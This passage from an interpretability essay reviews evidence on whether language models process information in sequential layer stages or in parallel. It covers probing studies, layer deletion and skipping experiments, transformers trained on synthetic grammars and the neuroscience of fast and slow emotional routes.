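*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) reanalysed these results. The expected layer correlates very strongly with a task's place in the classical pipeline ($r = 0.93$). But the original study's second measure, based on which layers a probe relies on most, correlates only weakly with it ($r = 0.32$). A task's place in the pipeline also correlates strongly and negatively with how concentrated its gains are ($r = -0.87$).

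A task whose gains are spread evenly over 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, while a task with all its gains near the bottom has a low one. The first task therefore appears to be processed later, even though the model starts on both at layer 1. Niu and colleagues report that the three most semantic tasks have no clear location, and that every task has its largest gain in the first four layers. They conclude that the data fit the parallel account equally well, with "stripes" of surface, syntactic and semantic information running side by side through the layers.

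They found similar problems in another well-known study of BERT, published by Jawahar and colleagues in 2019. That study placed surface information in the lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the upper layers. The rank correlation between layer and linguistic level is 0.60 across all ten tasks, but only 0.27 without the two surface tasks. Accuracy at detecting a sentence's tense differs by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

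The choice of examples can also change the order. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, looked at how many tokens the model needs to use to predict a label. Within every range of lengths they tested, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than names. But the order reverses if all the dependencies span at least nine tokens and all the names span three to five. By varying the mix of lengths, they could get 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

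The amount of text each task requires could affect Keeman's order in the same way. He could control for this by comparing the two tasks only on stories where the decisive details are equally far apart. If the gap then disappeared, it would be due to the stories and wouldn't require two stages in the model.

### Deleting and swapping layers

If each layer needs the result of the one before, changing their order should cause serious damage. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, using GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, then compared the altered model's next-token predictions with the original's on text from a large public collection.

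The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy when layers were deleted or swapped. The first layer was the main exception, since deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less damage than deleting one, so a layer's work is often still useful when done slightly too early or too late. Lad and colleagues suggest that such a network resembles a group of shallower networks that jointly determine the output, so no single one is essential.

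This is evidence against a pipeline in which every layer depends on the one just before it, but weaker evidence against a pipeline of longer stages. If layers 1 to 4 detect emotion and layers 5 to 10 categorize it, swapping layers 7 and 8 doesn't change the order of the stages. Only swapping layers 4 and 5 would cross the boundary, and even that moves each layer by just one position. The averages also cover all kinds of tokens, many of them easy to predict, so they could hide severe damage in the few cases where the model has to work in steps.

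Lad and colleagues themselves propose four stages, based partly on these experiments and partly on other measurements:

| Proposed stage | What the layers do | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine pieces of words into words and names | Damage to the first layer is catastrophic; attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the meaning of the text | Probe accuracy rises, but the next token is still far from settled |
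| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, neurons appear that raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unsuitable candidates | Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become more common |

They call this a hypothesis and add that the boundaries are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and the model may process some kinds of token differently. The measurements show that layers at different depths do different things, but not that removing the specific result of an earlier stage makes a later one fail, which a processing stage in the full sense requires.

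The four stages also leave Keeman's question open. Detecting and categorizing emotion would both belong mostly to feature engineering, since both concern the meaning of the text. A model with all four stages could distinguish emotions by a pipeline, by parallel computations or by strengthening a single signal.

### What layers pass on to later layers

A more direct test is to skip a layer and see whether later layers change what they do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, mostly with ten school mathematics problems. If layer $\ell$ normally adds the vector $c_\ell$ to the residual stream, and adds $\bar{c}_\ell$ when an earlier layer $s$ is missing, its dependence on layer $s$ is

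$$D_{s\to\ell} = \frac{\lVert c_\ell - \bar{c}_\ell\rVert}{\lVert c_\ell\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that layer $\ell$ behaves exactly as before. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over all tokens and problems so that rare cases of dependence would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changes the later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half has little effect on the layers after it, though it still affects the predicted token. The difference is even clearer when a layer is skipped only for earlier tokens. Skipping a second-half layer then has almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The first half evidently computes results that other layers and tokens reuse, while the layers in the second half barely depend on one another and mostly adjust the prediction for the current token.

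Keeman's two-way probe saturates in the first half of the network, and Tak and colleagues' patches begin to transfer emotions around the middle. If the same division holds in their smaller models, a coarse-to-fine pipeline is possible, because early layers pass on something that later layers need. The measurement doesn't show what that is. It could be information about who the characters are rather than a general emotional signal.

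Csordás and colleagues also looked for pipelines in questions that take several steps, where one would most expect them. If a model solves such questions step by step, it should use deeper layers for questions with more steps, and information needed for a later step should stay important into later layers. They found neither pattern. The depth of the layers that mattered didn't increase with the number of steps or the difficulty of the problem. In an arithmetic example run on Llama 3.1 8B, all parts of the problem remained important until the middle of the network. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear.

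This contrasts with *Addition in Four Movements*, which inferred a sequence of steps from the layers where probes became accurate. The two studies used different models and problems, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the contrast shows why inferring steps from probe accuracy requires a causal test, even for a task that people naturally do in steps. If a model doesn't do arithmetic in steps, we also can't assume that it processes emotions that way.

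Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that deeper models spread similar computations over more layers. Keeman's two-way probe doesn't fit this pattern, because it saturates at about the same layer number in every model.

The study's most useful tool for testing the pipeline account removes one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and leaves everything else unchanged. In Llama 3.1 70B, this revealed a few pairs of layers, not always close together, in which the later layer builds directly on the earlier one. A researcher could adapt the tool to Keeman's stories by removing only the emotional-neutral difference that layers 1 to 4 added and checking which later layers' outputs change. Those layers would be candidates for a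 categorization stage, but the full erasure experiment would still be needed to show that their output matters for naming the emotion.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta and colleagues also find that later layers mainly refine the output. When they converted the activations of early layers into next-token predictions, they often got common words, which later layers replaced with words that fit the context. On multiple-choice questions, the models settled on the answer format in the first half of the layers and chose the answer only towards the end. This order is coarse to fine, but it concerns the form of the output. Keeman's prompt requires an emotion word for every story, so settling on that form wouldn't separate emotional stories from neutral ones.

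The studies disagree about which parts of the later layers do the refining. Lad and colleagues emphasize MLPs, and Csordás and colleagues find that attention's contribution drops especially sharply around the middle. By contrast, Kervadec and colleagues traced the computation in several language models in 2026 and found that attention heads dominate the effect of the later layers, according to the summary by Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. The size of a layer's contribution and its effect on the output are different measures, which may explain the disagreement.

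The only comparable data on emotion suggest that models differ. van der Ben and colleagues measured how similar the arrangement of 171 emotion vectors is from layer to layer. In Apertus-8B, the arrangement hardly changes from layer 2 to layer 11, changes substantially from layer 11 to layer 21, and hardly changes after that. This looks like two stages with a transition between them. In Gemma-4-E4B, the arrangement changes gradually throughout, which is consistent with each layer making small adjustments. Valence also becomes prominent early in Gemma and late in Apertus, so a sequence found in one model may not hold in another.

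### Transformers trained on a known grammar

Nobody knows which intermediate results a model needs to recognize grief, so a probe for "emotional" may test for a step that doesn't exist. Parley avoided this problem by training small transformers on an artificial language for which the best possible method is known.

Each sentence in this language comes from a hidden tree. A symbol at the top splits into two or three symbols, each of these splits again, and a third round of splitting produces the visible tokens. There are eight possible symbols at each level. The model sees every token except the last, which it has to predict. Three neighbouring tokens that look like a unit may be the end of one phrase and the beginning of the next.

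The best method is the inside–outside algorithm. Its inside pass works up from the tokens and calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of text. Its outside pass works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out false phrases and predict the missing token.

Because Parley designed the grammar, he could also calculate how well a predictor can do with only part of this knowledge. The measure is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token. With $v = 8$ symbols per level and a share $f = 1/4$ of all combinations allowed, a predictor that uses only the two preceding tokens has a loss of about

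$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2 \approx 1.21$$

On average, $vf = 2$ tokens can complete a group of three. The second term is the added loss when a predictor can't distinguish whether the last token completes a group of three or a pair. A predictor that rules out the pair reaches a loss of $\ln(vf) \approx 0.69$, and one that also uses more levels of the grammar can go lower.

During training, the loss falls in steps and levels off near these calculated values. Each step coincides with a hidden symbol becoming readable to a probe, and symbols closer to the top of the tree become readable later. The test sentences consist entirely of groups of three. Only about one in 8,000 training sentences has this form, so the model can't have memorized the test sentences.

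When a model's loss falls below the best value possible without a piece of information, the model must be using that information in some form. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score alone. But for Keeman's stories, no one can calculate how well a model could name emotions without first detecting that a story is emotional.

These steps occur during training, between about a thousand and about two million updates. The order across the layers of the finished model is different. In models with 6 and 12 layers, the hidden symbol closest to the top of the tree, which the model learns last, is fully readable by the middle layer. If the layers followed the order of learning, that symbol would become readable in the final layers. The second half of the network then gradually improves the prediction of the missing token.

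So the first half of the network goes from specific to general, from tokens to small phrases to large ones, and the second half returns to a specific token. Whether the coarse or the fine label becomes readable first can therefore depend on whether the labels describe the input or the coming output. Keeman probes the model at the colon just before it names an emotion, where information about both is likely to be present.

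The training data also affect how the model uses its layers. When every sentence had the same tree shape, a three-layer model handled one level of the grammar per layer, and a probe after layer $k$ could predict the token as well as $k$ levels of rules allow. This is about as close as these studies come to a pipeline with one stage per layer. When tree shapes varied, a three-layer model didn't reach the best loss, even when it was widened to have roughly as many parameters as the six-layer model that did. Parley suspects that four layers are the minimum, which would mean that the task requires several sequential steps.

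Parley showed that the models use wider context and that probes can read the relevant hidden symbols, but he didn't remove a symbol from the activations to test whether the prediction depends on it. His setting would allow an unusually exact test. If the model needs the top symbol in the middle layer, erasing it there should raise the loss to about the value calculated for a predictor without that level of the grammar. A larger increase would show that the erasure damaged something else, and a smaller one would show that the model has another way to get the information.

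### Do networks learn broad distinctions first?

One reason to expect coarse distinctions before fine ones comes from the theory of learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, learning facts such as "a canary can fly" and "an oak has bark". The network learns each distinction between the items separately. How fast it does so depends on the distinction's strength $s$, which is greater the more properties differ between the groups. For two layers of weights, and with idealized inputs, the learned strength at time $t$ is

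$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

$a_0$ is the small initial strength and $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Animals and plants differ in more properties than canaries and robins do. If the broad distinction has strength 4, the narrow one has strength 2, and $a_0$ is 0.001, the network has half learned the broad distinction at $t = 1.04\tau$ and the narrow one at $t = 1.90\tau$. Under these assumptions, a network with a single layer of weights learns both at the same rate, so depth contributes to the difference in timing.

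By the same reasoning, a language model might learn to separate emotional from neutral text before it learns to separate grief from terror, since the broader distinction affects more of the words that follow. But the theory is about the order of learning during training. The trained network's hidden layer contains both broad and narrow distinctions, so a probe could not read one but not the other at any layer. Similar caution applies to real models, because the main label in the moral-language study described earlier was readable in all 16 layers from step 4,000 onwards.

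The theory does predict that stronger distinctions take up more space in the finished network's hidden layer, in proportion to $\sqrt{s}$ if both layers of weights contribute equally. A probe could therefore read the coarse label from noisier activations or with fewer examples than it would need for the fine label. This fits a pipeline no better than it fits the single-signal account, in which the coarse label is just easier to read.

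Image models may seem to provide better evidence of an order across layers. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in four 12-layer vision transformers with the word that best describes the images each neuron responds to most. Colour labels dominate the first layer and almost disappear by the last, while labels for objects, plants and animals become more common. The number of different labels roughly doubles from early to late layers. In one model, 19 neurons in the first layer had the label "green". The architecture doesn't force this order, because attention can combine information from the whole image even in the first layer.

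These models go from simple features to complex ones, which is the sense of "coarse" that concerns ease. Green is simpler than an elephant or a violin, but it is not a broader category that contains them, so the results don't show that a model recognizes an animal before it recognizes an elephant. Dorszewski and colleagues also analysed only the more reliably labelled neurons, about 320 of the 768 in each layer, so the rest of each layer remains undescribed.

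### The fast and slow routes in the brain

Keeman takes his analogy from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Joseph LeDoux described two routes to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in responding to threats. His evidence came largely from rats that had learned to fear a sound. The "low road" runs directly from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, to the amygdala. The "high road" passes through the cortex first, which takes longer but provides a more detailed analysis. For example, a hiker might jump back from a curved stick before recognizing that it isn't a snake.

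Keeman gives times of about 12 milliseconds for the low road and 40 for the high road. He also cites recordings of electrical activity in the human brain, which responds to emotional significance after about 100 to 200 milliseconds and to the specific category after about 250 to 400. He thinks this resembles the early detection and later categorization he found in language models. He calls it a structural analogy for naming the difference, and says he isn't claiming that language models have an amygdala or that their layers correspond to brain pathways.

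The neuroscience is disputed. Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs argued in 2010 that there was little evidence for a separate fast route for emotional images in humans and other primates. The visual cortex also responds quickly, through many parallel connections, and they thought the amygdala worked with the cortex to evaluate what matters to the organism. In their "many roads" view, a crude emotional judgement need not come before a detailed one.

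Even if LeDoux's scheme is right for human vision, it is closer to parallel computations that finish at different times than to the pipeline Keeman needs. Both routes start at the thalamus, and the cortex analyses the snake-like shape from its own sensory input, without first needing the amygdala's output. The routes are not fully independent, because the amygdala sends signals back to the cortex. If language models worked like LeDoux's scheme, they could still tell grief from terror after a researcher had erased the early signal.
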